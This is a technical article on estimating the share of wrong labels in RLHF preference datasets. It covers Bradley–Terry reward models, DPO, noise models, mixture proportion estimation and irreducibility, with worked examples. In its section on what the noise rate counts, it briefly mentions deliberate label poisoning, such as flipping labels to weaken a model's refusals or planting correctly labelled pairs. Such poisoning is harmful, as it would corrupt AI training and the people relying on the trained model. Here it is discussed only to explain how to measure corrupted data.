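# Estimating how much of a preference dataset is corrupted before discarding any of it

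## What counts as corrupted feedback, and why estimate its share?

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response a judge preferred. AI developers train language models on these pairs so that the models give answers people like better.

Some labels in a preference dataset are wrong, for example because a judge clicked the wrong button or missed a factual error in the answer that reads more smoothly. The noise rate, ε, is the share of all labels in the dataset that are wrong, and ε̂ is an estimate of it. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives sizes from 10,000 to 300,000 examples for preference datasets, far too many to recheck cheaply by hand. Developers who want to remove the wrong labels therefore often have a program rank the pairs by how suspicious they look and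 drop a fixed share from the top, implicitly using that share as a guess at ε.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference datasets differ in who wrote the responses and who compared them. People ranked responses written by language models for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, and for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For OpenAssistant and Stanford Human Preferences, as Shen and colleagues note, people compared responses by human writers. Language models now often supply the labels too, so a labeling error may come from a person or a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the use of model labels to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle.

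Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to the preference pairs. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to labels. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a judge prefers a is

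p = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the probability that a is preferred is p = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Developers train the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the dataset, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and using it doesn't require believing that human values are literally a single number.

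*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. It used the fact that, at the optimum of the RLHF objective, the reward of a response equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model produces response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels the prompt term, leaving a Bradley–Terry formula written entirely in language-model probabilities. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

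DPO weights each pair by how badly the current model misorders it. A pair that the model already orders correctly, with a reward gap of 2, gets a weight of 0.12. Reversing the label raises the weight to 0.88, so a wrong label on this easy pair affects the model about seven times as strongly as the right one would. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite this weighting as a reason why ordinary reward models and DPO overfit to mislabelled pairs.

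### What the noise rate counts

The clean label is the one the intended judging process would have given. A flip is an error that reverses it, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are flipped. In a dataset, though, a flip looks exactly like several other things.

Labels can disagree without being corrupted when the pair is a close call, one on which careful judges split. With a score gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 27 in 100 clean labels will go to the lower-scoring response, and none of those 27 is a mistake. Even one person may choose differently when judging the same pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much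 better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are a small sample, but lower consistency on the "slightly better" pairs is what close calls would produce.

Close calls also make disagreement between raters a poor estimate of ε, because raters can disagree on them without either label being corrupted. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between raters on general instruction tasks. Two raters with no corrupted labels would agree at that rate if each independently picked the better response with probability 0.84.

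Raters can also disagree because they have lasting preferences, such as one for short answers and another for long ones, and each would make the same choice again next week. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Leaving out cases in which everyone had at most a slight preference, raters took opposite sides in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, respectively, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another on the causes, so these percentages are rough, but most of the disagreements had a sensible reason.

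*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies variation in ratings according to the task, as noise if it hides a true label and as signal if it comes from the rater's own beliefs. The noise rate ε excludes variation that comes from raters' beliefs, unless the developers intended raters to apply a written policy. In that case, a rater who follows personal taste against the policy has made an error, and ε includes it.

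Deliberate corruption adds to ε only when it makes a label differ from the clean one. Someone who reverses labels on purpose, say to weaken a model's refusals, does add to ε, but a model of random slips will describe the attacker's choice of labels badly. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) treats such poisoning attacks separately from noise processes. It also covers a malicious-noise model, in which the adversary may alter the example as well as its label. An attacker can likewise plant new prompts and responses with correct labels, which add nothing to ε. Irrelevant or incoherent responses that nobody planted may also add nothing to ε. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set these apart from flips, since they can spoil a pair without reversing its label.

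### How flips spread over the data

Two datasets with the same noise rate ε can have flips in quite different places. If ρ(x) is the probability that pair x is flipped, ε is the average of ρ(x) over the dataset. The standard noise models differ in what ρ(x) can depend on.

Under uniform noise, ρ(x) = ε for every pair. Let p be the probability that the clean label favours response a, and q the probability that the observed label does. The observed label favours a in two cases. Either the clean label favours a and no flip occurs, with probability p(1 − ε), or the clean label favours b and a flip occurs, with probability (1 − p)ε. Adding them gives

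q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this equation to describe noisy preferences. A pair with p = 1 has q = 1 − ε, a pair with p = 0 has q = ε, and a pair with p = 0.5 stays at 0.5. Uniform flips multiply each preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5, every q is 0.5 and the preference is lost, so this literature assumes a noise rate below one half.

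If the earlier pair, with a score gap of 1, is judged 1,000 times and ε is 10%, then on average 731 clean labels favour a and 269 favour b. Flips move 73 labels from a to b and 27 from b to a, which leaves 685 for a and 315 for b. Of the 315 labels for the weaker response, 242 are clean. Of the 100 flipped labels, 27 favour the stronger response, so a check against the better answer would miss them. A reward model that fits these labels exactly learns a gap of 0.78 instead of 1.

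Wang and colleagues avoid the complication by assuming that the clean preference is certain, so p = 1 for the better response. Every label for the weaker response then counts as a flip. Under that assumption, a noise rate of 10% in these 1,000 judgements would be counted as almost 32%.

Under class-dependent noise, the flip probability can vary only with the clean label. Under instance-dependent noise, it can also vary with the content of the example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes in its definitions that examples of the same class can then have different chances of a wrong label. Long technical answers, for instance, may be mislabeled more often than short ones. If the flip probability depends only on the pair, the equation keeps its form, but a function ρ(x) replaces the constant flip probability: q(x) = ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))p(x). Massart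 noise, another model in Diochnos's survey, is a restricted case in which ρ(x) may vary freely up to a ceiling below one half.

Robust statistics uses a different description, ε-contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues model the observed data as a mixture in which a share 1 − ε comes from the clean distribution and a share ε from a distribution of flipped pairs. If the flipped pairs are simply clean pairs with their labels reversed, the mixture reduces to uniform noise. Otherwise, the definition specifies the amount of contamination but little about its form.

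### One rate for pairs, two for single responses

In a preference pair, the two classes are "first response preferred" and "second response preferred". Judges who favour whichever response they read first will make more errors when the second is better. Suppose such a judge reverses 5% of the clean labels that favour the first response and 15% of those that favour the second. If the developers randomise the order before judging, the better response comes first half the time, so its chance of losing the label is (5% + 15%)/2 = 10%, whichever response it is. Shuffling the stored order after judging also equalises the average error rates, but the chance of each error still depends on the order the judge saw.

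The order in which two responses appear does sway some judges. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had two AI judges compare research ideas in both orders. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. On significance and clarity, Opus kept its verdict in only 72.3% to 76.0%. Some of those reversals may be close calls that could have changed even if the order had stayed the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), human raters' scores shifted by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale when they saw a pair again in reverse, but they were rating how similar the two responses were, not choosing the better one.

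Randomising the order of the responses removes only position bias. A judge who favours long answers still errs mostly on pairs where the shorter answer is better, so the noise remains instance-dependent.

Single responses labelled good or bad lack this symmetry. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer-checking, defines one rate, ρ⁺, for wrong responses that pass and another, ρ⁻, for right responses that fail. The equation for pairs becomes q = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p, where p is now the probability that a response is truly good. We can't merge the two rates by randomly swapping "good" and "bad", so *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) therefore estimates both from a small calibration set.

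The difference matters when developers split preference pairs into separately labelled responses. *KTO* (2024), which introduced a training method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, splits them by treating the winner as desirable and the loser as undesirable, and calls this a naive assumption. A flipped pair can then produce two wrong labels, and even a correctly labelled pair produces one if both responses are good, because the loser is still marked undesirable.

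### Whether there is a clean label to recover

All of this takes for granted that each pair has a fixed probability p behind its clean label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, name this the stable-target assumption and work out what happens without it. Their worry is that a rater under sustained strain, for example after hours of reading about abuse, may come to prefer answers that comfort at once over answers that turn to advice. They let the reward depend on the rater's state s, so that the preference probability becomes σ(r(a|s) − r(b|s)), and the dataset then records an average over whatever states the raters were in. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes the preference probability from p₀ to p₀ + δ, the average is

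(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an evenly balanced pair moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and a reward model that fits it exactly learns a gap of 0.12 where there was none. Collecting more labels does not correct this, because averaging reduces scatter around the mean and the mean itself has moved. The shift can happen without any coordination between raters. Shared working conditions only make it harder to measure. For example, with raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones. Uniform flips cannot cause this shift because they leave a probability of 0.50 unchanged.

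At least 3 in 100 labels on such a pair are flips if the developers wanted the judgement of a rested rater, but none are if they wanted the judgement of whoever was at the desk. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration, and they present the mechanism as a hypothesis. The strain they document comes mainly from content moderation, and they claim no direct evidence that it has altered preference labels. Whatever the data turn out to show, a noise rate has a value only relative to a stated judging process.

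*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of a more basic problem than reversed labels. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies, one rater gave the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, answers from people who had no opinion to report. Such an answer has no clean label that an error could have reversed. The 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably rest on stable preferences. Estimating ε therefore makes sense for at least those pairs.

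### Why a ranking is not enough

Selection-based training means training only on the examples judged likely to be clean. A program gives every pair a suspicion score, which may be the pair's loss under a model trained on the whole dataset or, in the method of Fujisawa and colleagues, how improbable its label is under a model trained to resist flipped labels. The developers then discard the share of pairs with the highest scores, called the discard rate d, and train on the rest.

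Sorting the pairs doesn't determine the discard rate d. Even a perfect ranking, which puts every flipped pair above every clean one, doesn't show where the flips end. The right d would be ε, the share of pairs that are flipped, so ε has to be known. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 1,000 flips, discarding the top 10% would remove all the flips and nothing else. With 2,500 flips, the same cut would leave 1,500 among the 9,000 remaining pairs, a sixth of the training data. Setting d above ε would throw away sound labels.

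Real rankings separate corrupted labels from clean ones less well than this, and the scores seldom show where to put the cutoff. A high loss can come from a flipped label or from a close call in which the clean label went to the less popular response. In the 1,000 judgements above, more than three quarters of the labels for the weaker response were clean. If a developer flags labels using a score threshold, the flagged share will include both kinds and may not equal ε.

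Methods that keep every pair and correct the training loss often need the corruption rate, ε, too. The loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues includes ε, which their theory assumes is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Wang and colleagues call the true rate unobservable in practice and treat the corresponding term as a tunable setting. Fujisawa and colleagues try to estimate the rate from the noisy data alone. Under uniform noise, any such attempt has to use the equation q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, where q can be estimated from the data but ε and p are both unknown.

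## When does noisy data determine its own noise rate?

Suppose a developer had unlimited labels and so knew q, the chance that the observed label favours the first response, exactly for every pair, and that q ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 across the dataset. Several noise rates would satisfy q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, where ε is the noise rate and p is the chance that a careful judge prefers the first response. If ε = 0, then p equals q, so careful judges split on every pair and no label is wrong. If ε = 0.15, p ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If ε = 0.22, p ranges from 0 to 1, so on some pairs the judges all agree. All three noise rates give the same label probabilities, so collecting more labels wouldn't help the developer choose between them.

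A noise rate is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data fixes it uniquely. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and p with 1 − p leaves q unchanged, so a dataset with 15% flips looks the same as one with 85% flips and the opposite preferences. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which fits the same equation to recorded preferences, accordingly calls the rate identifiable only below one half. Assuming that ε is below one half removes this ambiguity, but still leaves every value from 0 to 0.22 possible in the example. The developer also has to assume something about p, and statisticians have worked out what assumption is needed in a more general setting.

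### Mixture proportion estimation

Mixture proportion estimation means estimating what share of one distribution comes from a second, given samples of both. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give the example of a company that has some reviews it knows are positive and wants to know what share of all comments on a product are positive. Let F be the distribution of all comments, H that of positive comments and G that of the rest. Then

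F = (1 − κ)G + κH,

where κ is the share the company wants. It has samples of F and H but none of G.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose comments come in three types, with the invented frequencies below. The last two columns give what G would have to be for two different values of κ.

| Type of comment | H (positive) | F (all) | F ÷ H | G if κ = 0.3 | G if κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 17% | 0% |
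| Mixed | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 26% | 20% |
| Complaint only | 0% | 40% | – | 57% | 80% |

Both versions of G are proper distributions, and both reproduce F exactly. Some of the praise-only comments come from people who didn't mean it if κ = 0.3, but none do if κ = 0.5. The company has no sample of G, so it can't tell which value of κ is correct.

The same thing happens with any F and H. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, show this by taking a correct decomposition and moving a little of H, an amount δ no larger than κ, into the unknown component:

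F = (1 − κ + δ)G′ + (κ − δ)H, where G′ = ((1 − κ)G + δH)/(1 − κ + δ).

G′ is a weighted average of two distributions, so it is itself a distribution, and the new decomposition fits the data as well as the old one. Starting from κ = 0.5 in the table and moving δ = 0.2 gives the column for κ = 0.3. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) proves that the proportions that fit form an interval from just above zero to some maximum. A plot of how well each proportion fits the data should therefore be flat up to the maximum and decline after it.

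The maximum, unlike κ, is identifiable. Taking κH out of F must leave a non-negative amount of every kind of example, so κ can't exceed the ratio f(x)/h(x) of the two densities at any x that H can produce. The maximal proportion of H in F is therefore

κ(F|H) = ess inf f(x)/h(x), over all x with h(x) > 0.

The essential infimum, "ess inf", is the lowest value the ratio reaches or approaches, ignoring sets of examples with zero probability. In the table it is 0.50, the ratio for comments that contain only praise. If κ were 0.6, G would have to contain a negative number of these comments.

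Blanchard and colleagues call G irreducible with respect to H if G isn't itself a mixture containing some H. Under this assumption, irreducibility, the true κ equals κ(F|H). Without it,

κ(F|H) = κ + (1 − κ)κ(G|H).

If the true κ in the table is 0.3, the maximal share of H in G is 0.286, so the maximal proportion is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.5. The added term is never negative, so apart from sampling error, a method that estimates the maximal proportion can overestimate κ but not underestimate it.

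Irreducibility allows G and H to overlap. Two bell curves of equal width with different centres satisfy it even though each covers the whole line, because the ratio of G to H falls towards zero far out on H's side. If G is the wider curve, it is larger in both tails, so the ratio never approaches zero and the assumption fails. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) defends a slightly stronger condition with the example of handwritten digits. Some 3s look like 8s, but each digit also has examples that nobody could mistake for another digit.

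*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, lists other assumptions that make κ identifiable, such as no overlap between the classes, or an anchor set, which is a region that contains only positive examples. All of them imply irreducibility. Researchers accept these stronger assumptions partly because they guarantee faster convergence. Under irreducibility alone, an estimate can approach κ arbitrarily slowly as the samples grow. With an anchor set, the error is guaranteed to shrink roughly like √(log n/n) for samples of size n.

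### From wrong labels to mixtures

Label noise doesn't immediately fit this pattern, since there is no pure sample of anything. Call "first response preferred" class 1 and "second response preferred" class 0. Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of pairs whose clean label is 1 or 0, and let P̃₁ and P̃₀ be the distributions of pairs whose observed label is 1 or 0. If π₁ and π₀ are the shares of wrong labels within each observed class, then

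P̃₁ = (1 − π₁)P₁ + π₁P₀ and P̃₀ = (1 − π₀)P₀ + π₀P₁.

A developer has samples of P̃₁ and P̃₀ only. Clayton Scott, Gilles Blanchard and Gregory Handy found a way around this in 2013, which the 2016 paper extends. They use each noisy class as the known component of the other. Solving the right-hand equation for P₀ and putting the result into the left-hand one gives

P̃₁ = (1 − κ₁)P₁ + κ₁P̃₀, with κ₁ = π₁/(1 − π₀).

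Exchanging the classes gives

P̃₀ = (1 − κ₀)P₀ + κ₀P̃₁, with κ₀ = π₀/(1 − π₁).

Each line is now a mixture proportion problem. In the one for κ₁, F is P̃₁, H is P̃₀ and the unobserved G is P₁. The step requires π₀ + π₁ < 1, which means roughly that most labels are right. Once the developer has estimated κ₁ and κ₀, the shares of wrong labels follow:

π₁ = κ₁(1 − κ₀)/(1 − κ₀κ₁) and π₀ = κ₀(1 − κ₁)/(1 − κ₀κ₁).

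If 20% of the labels in each observed class are wrong, then κ₁ = κ₀ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the inversion recovers the noise rate, 0.25 × 0.75/(1 − 0.0625) = 0.2. The proportion κ is larger than the noise rate because only 80% of P̃₀ truly belongs to class 0, so it takes a quarter of P̃₀ to account for the 20% of P̃₁ that truly belongs to class 0 (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). A developer who mistook κ for the noise rate would estimate 25% instead of 20%.

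Preference pairs fall under this symmetric case if the noise is uniform and the developers randomise the order of the responses. Half of the labels then favour the first response and half favour the second, and π₁ = π₀ = ε.

For the developer to recover the right π₁ and π₀, each clean class must be irreducible with respect to the other, which Blanchard and colleagues call mutual irreducibility. They also work out which noise rates are consistent with the data without this condition. If the maximal proportions are both 0.25, the observed classes may have no wrong labels, 25% in one class and none in the other, or 20% in both. The possible combinations fill a four-sided region, and the mutually irreducible solution, 20% in both, is the corner with the largest total. It also makes the two clean classes as different from each other as possible. Methods that rely on irreducibility therefore estimate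 the largest total noise consistent with the data.

Blanchard and colleagues argue for this corner by proving that any rule for recovering clean distributions must choose the mutually irreducible solution if it meets four requirements. The rule must work for any two different noisy distributions, treat the classes alike, and respond continuously to changes in the noise. If it has declared two distributions clean, it must also recover them after adding a little noise. The theorem doesn't apply to less general rules, such as one that assumes both classes are bell curves. It shows that mutual irreducibility is a natural convention, but gives no reason to think that the clean preferences in a particular dataset satisfy it.

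### The ceiling on ε

For preference pairs, all of this reduces to a simple calculation. With the two observed classes equally common, the density ratio between them at pair x is q(x)/(1 − q(x)). Its smallest value is κ, and converting κ back into a noise rate gives the smallest q. We can get the same result from the noise equation, which implies

min(q, 1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε) min(p, 1 − p).

The last term can't be negative, so ε is at most the smallest value of min(q, 1 − q) in the dataset. ε equals that value only if p reaches or approaches 0 or 1 somewhere. A pair with p = 0 or p = 1 is an anchor point, an example whose clean label is certain, so any disagreement about it is noise. Preference pairs need only one kind of anchor point, because swapping the responses turns p = 1 into p = 0. Datasets of single responses labelled good or bad need two kinds, responses that are certainly good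 and responses that are certainly bad.

Without anchor points, the method overestimates the noise rate, as in the example at the start of this section. Let the true noise rate be 0.15 and let p range from 0.1 to 0.9. The smallest q is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, the largest is 0.78, and the method returns 0.22. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a developer who trusted this figure would discard 2,200 pairs when only 1,500 labels were wrong. Even with a perfect ranking, 700 of the discarded labels would be correct.

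The Bradley–Terry model never gives p = 1 for a finite gap between the scores of two responses, so it allows no exact anchor points. The resulting error depends on the largest gap in the dataset. The table shows what an irreducibility-based method would return with unlimited data.

| Largest score gap | p for the better response | Estimate if ε = 5% | Estimate if ε = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 29.2% | 33.8% |
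| 2.2 | 0.90 | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 5.6% | 15.5% |

The relative error is larger when fewer labels are flipped. With a largest gap of 2.2, a dataset with 5% flips appears to have almost three times as many. A gap of 5 makes the estimate nearly right, so the method only needs some pairs on which judges almost never disagree for good reasons.

The ceiling is still useful when there are no anchor points. If noise is uniform and the smallest q is 0.22, at most 22% of the labels are flipped, so a developer who discards 30% of the dataset must be discarding some clean labels. The data provide no corresponding floor, because ε = 0 always fits.

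### Do preference data contain anchor points?

Whether noisy data determines its own noise rate depends partly on what the clean label means. Wang and colleagues assume that the clean label is certain, which they describe as standard practice, and this makes every pair an anchor point. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training models to predict how preferences are distributed, instead defines the true preference as an average over the population of annotators. If each annotator has a fixed opinion, p is the share of people who prefer a given response, and an anchor point requires everybody to prefer the same one. If one annotator in 100 disagrees on the most one-sided pair, p = 0.99 and the estimate in the example rises only from 0.15 to 0.157. If one in ten disagrees, the estimate is 0.22, as before.

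It is easy to imagine pairs that are close to certain, such as one where only one response gives the right sum, or one where a response is incoherent. These would serve the same purpose as the very clear handwriting. The approach works reasonably well on real handwriting. Blanchard and colleagues mislabelled images of 3s and 8s so that 10% of one observed class and 25% of the other were wrong, and their preferred estimator returned 13% and 26%.

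But developers have a reason to leave such pairs out of preference datasets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives an upper bound on the error in an estimated reward gap, and the bound has p(1 − p) in its denominator. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the bound is roughly 25 times looser at p = 0.99. The paper concludes that people should compare responses that are relatively close in reward. Following that advice would produce a dataset that is good for fitting a reward model, but its noise rate would be hard to estimate from the data alone.

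Irreducibility may also fail for preference datasets because they usually record the prompt and the responses but not the rater's tastes. Where tastes differ, p may stay well away from both 0 and 1 on nearly every pair. Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem, which they call global uncertainty, when a company predicts who will buy a product. They point out that irreducibility probably fails there because a finite list of facts about a customer never makes a purchase certain.

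Agreement between raters is weak evidence for anchor points when there are few raters. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills in language models, three annotators each gave every sample one of four labels, and all three agreed on 39.18% of the samples. Random guessing would have produced 6.25%, so the annotators clearly shared many judgements. But three people choosing between two responses would all agree 73% of the time on a pair with p = 0.9, the same p that led to the wrong answer of 0.22.

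Pairs on which model judges are unanimous are no safer as anchor points. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compares how three language models and four human annotators choose between corrections of ungrammatical sentences. The humans judged 50 pairs on which the models were unanimous. When the humans reached a consensus, it matched the models' choice 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for pairs on which the models split two to one. Unanimity does pick out clearer pairs, but where the humans reached a consensus, a method that used these pairs as anchor points would treat labels matching that consensus as noise about a fifth of the time.

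The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations, even for the "much better" pairs, the only ones the researchers kept for testing models. If we ignore ties and assume that all these pairs had the same q and that the two judgements were independent, the 73.9% rate of repeated choices corresponds to q ≈ 0.85. Either anchor points with 15% noise or noiseless pairs with p = 0.85 would produce that value.

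A developer also cannot test for irreducibility using the noisy data. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that checking it would take a sample of G, which the developer does not have. In preference data, the labels with ε = 0.15 and no anchor points have the same distribution as the labels with ε = 0.22 and many anchor points, so no statistical test can distinguish the two cases.

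Developers could plant anchor points by adding pairs in which one response is plainly wrong. This works only if judges mislabel the planted pairs as often as the others, which is doubtful because the planted pairs are so easy.

### What can replace irreducibility?

Yao and colleagues try to make the assumption true by changing the problem. Their method, regrouping, takes the part of G that lies in some set A and counts it as belonging to H. The new unknown component has nothing in A while the new known one does, so irreducibility holds. The maximal proportion becomes

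κ′ = κ + (1 − κ)G(A),

where G(A) is the share of G in A. This is still too high, but it is closer to κ than the original estimate if G(A) is small enough. Take the reviews again, with a true κ of 0.3, and let A be the comments that contain only praise. They make up 17% of G, so κ′ = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.42. The ordinary method gives 0.5.

To do this properly, the company would need to take comments out of G, but it has no comments from G. Yao and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They train a classifier to tell samples of F from samples of H, then copy the tenth of the F sample that looks least like F into the H sample. On nine real datasets, this reduced the average error of each of the five estimators they tried, though only by 0.006 to 0.025.

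Zhu and colleagues object that this practical version, unlike the one in the theorem, copies examples from F whether or not irreducibility holds. They prove that when it does hold, the estimate is too low. In the reviews example, if the two samples are the same size, copying a tenth of F, all of it pure praise, into the H sample raises its share of praise from 60% to about 64% and lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.47. F and H are the same whether the true κ is 0.3 or 0.5, so the estimate falls to 0.47 either way, which reduces the error in the first case but introduces one in the second. No procedure that uses only samples of F and H can avoid this. Regrouping can reduce an existing bias, but the company still needs some reason to believe there is one.

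Zhu and colleagues add outside information instead. Let s be the highest probability, anywhere in some region A, that an example drawn from F came from H. They show that

κ = s × ess inf f(x)/h(x), with x now restricted to A.

Irreducibility is the special case in which s = 1 and A covers everything H can produce. The generalisation requires us to know how uncertain the clearest example in some region is, but no example has to be certain. Suppose the company learns that 60% of the comments containing only praise are sincere. Then s = 0.6, the density ratio for these comments is 0.5, and κ = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

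In practice, the method runs an existing estimator on a thinned sample. The company would keep each comment that contains only praise with probability 0.6 and keep all the others, which leaves 88% of F. The maximal proportion of H in what remains is 0.34, so the estimate for F is 0.88 × 0.34 ≈ 0.3. A cautious guess does no harm in the limit. If the company knew only that at most 80% of the praise was sincere, its estimate would be 0.4, which is still better than 0.5. In experiments where irreducibility failed, thinning usually helped. On simulated gamma-ray data, it cut one estimator's average error from 0.045 to 0.013, while regrouping raised it to 0.117. Thinning made another estimator slightly worse on synthetic data.

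The same idea works for preference pairs. If m is the smallest value of min(p, 1 − p) in the dataset and q_min the smallest value of min(q, 1 − q), then

ε = (q_min − m)/(1 − 2m).

In the example, m = 0.1 gives the correct answer, (0.22 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.15. But a developer who believed m was 0.05 would get 0.19, and one who believed it was 0.15 would get 0.10. An error in m therefore produces an error of almost the same size in ε. To know m, the developer has to know how often careful judges would disagree on the clearest pairs, and the noisy labels don't contain that information. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, likewise object that the quantity the general method needs is usually unavailable.

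One way to get outside information is to collect some clean labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an expert on only part of the data could supply the bound for that part. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean feedback labels to estimate the noise in a larger preference dataset. Its guarantee assumes, in place of irreducibility, that each small neighbourhood contains examples of both clean labels and that the method's reconstruction of the clean preferences converges to the truth.

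Hirose and colleagues avoid the need for clean labels by making an assumption about the examples' features. Suppose two features are statistically independent among pairs with clean label 1. Mixing in pairs with clean label 0 generally makes them dependent, since each feature then carries information about the class and so about the other feature. We can then look for the weighted combination of P̃₁ and P̃₀ that removes the dependence. With 20% wrong labels in each class, that combination is (4/3)P̃₁ − (1/3)P̃₀, which equals P₁ because the P₀ terms cancel. A similar search for P₀ gives the other weights, and together they determine π₁ and π₀ without anchor points.

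This assumption can be tested, and Hirose and colleagues provide a test that uses only the two noisy samples. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) extend the approach to more than two components in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, and check the independence of each recovered component on held-out data. They tried it on data from flow cytometry, which measures several properties of individual cells. The assumption may be harder to meet with preference pairs, because length, detail and formatting tend to go together even among pairs with the same clean label. A developer would first have to find two features that don't.

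## How do general-purpose methods estimate the noise rate?

Even if the noise rate is identifiable, a developer has to estimate it from a limited number of labels with an imperfect model. Most methods come from ordinary classification, though Fujisawa and colleagues built Hölder-DPO for preference data. The classification methods mostly start with a classifier trained on the noisy labels. For preference data, this classifier can be a reward model. The gap between its scores for the two responses gives q̂, an estimate of the chance that the observed label favours the first response.

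One example can illustrate most of the methods. A developer has 20,000 preference pairs with the responses in random order. Uniform noise has flipped 20% of the labels, and the clean label is certain for many of the pairs. The developer trains a classifier on half of the pairs and holds out the other 10,000 to estimate the noise rate. In the held-out half, 5,000 labels favor the first response and 5,000 favor the second.

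### Mixture proportion estimators

These methods treat the distribution of pairs labelled "first", F, as a mixture and estimate the largest share κ of it that could come from H, the distribution of pairs labelled "second". With uniform noise and balanced labels, the conversion formulas for wrong labels reduce to ε = κ/(1 + κ), so the correct κ in the example is 0.25. All these estimators require irreducibility or a stronger condition.

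The direct approach is to compute the ratio of F to H for every set of examples and take the smallest. Blanchard and colleagues proved that an estimator of this kind converges. But Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016) point out in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* that searching every set is impractical. Even searching only simple shapes such as balls takes on the order of N^d steps for N examples with d features, or about 10^40 for 10,000 examples with ten features.

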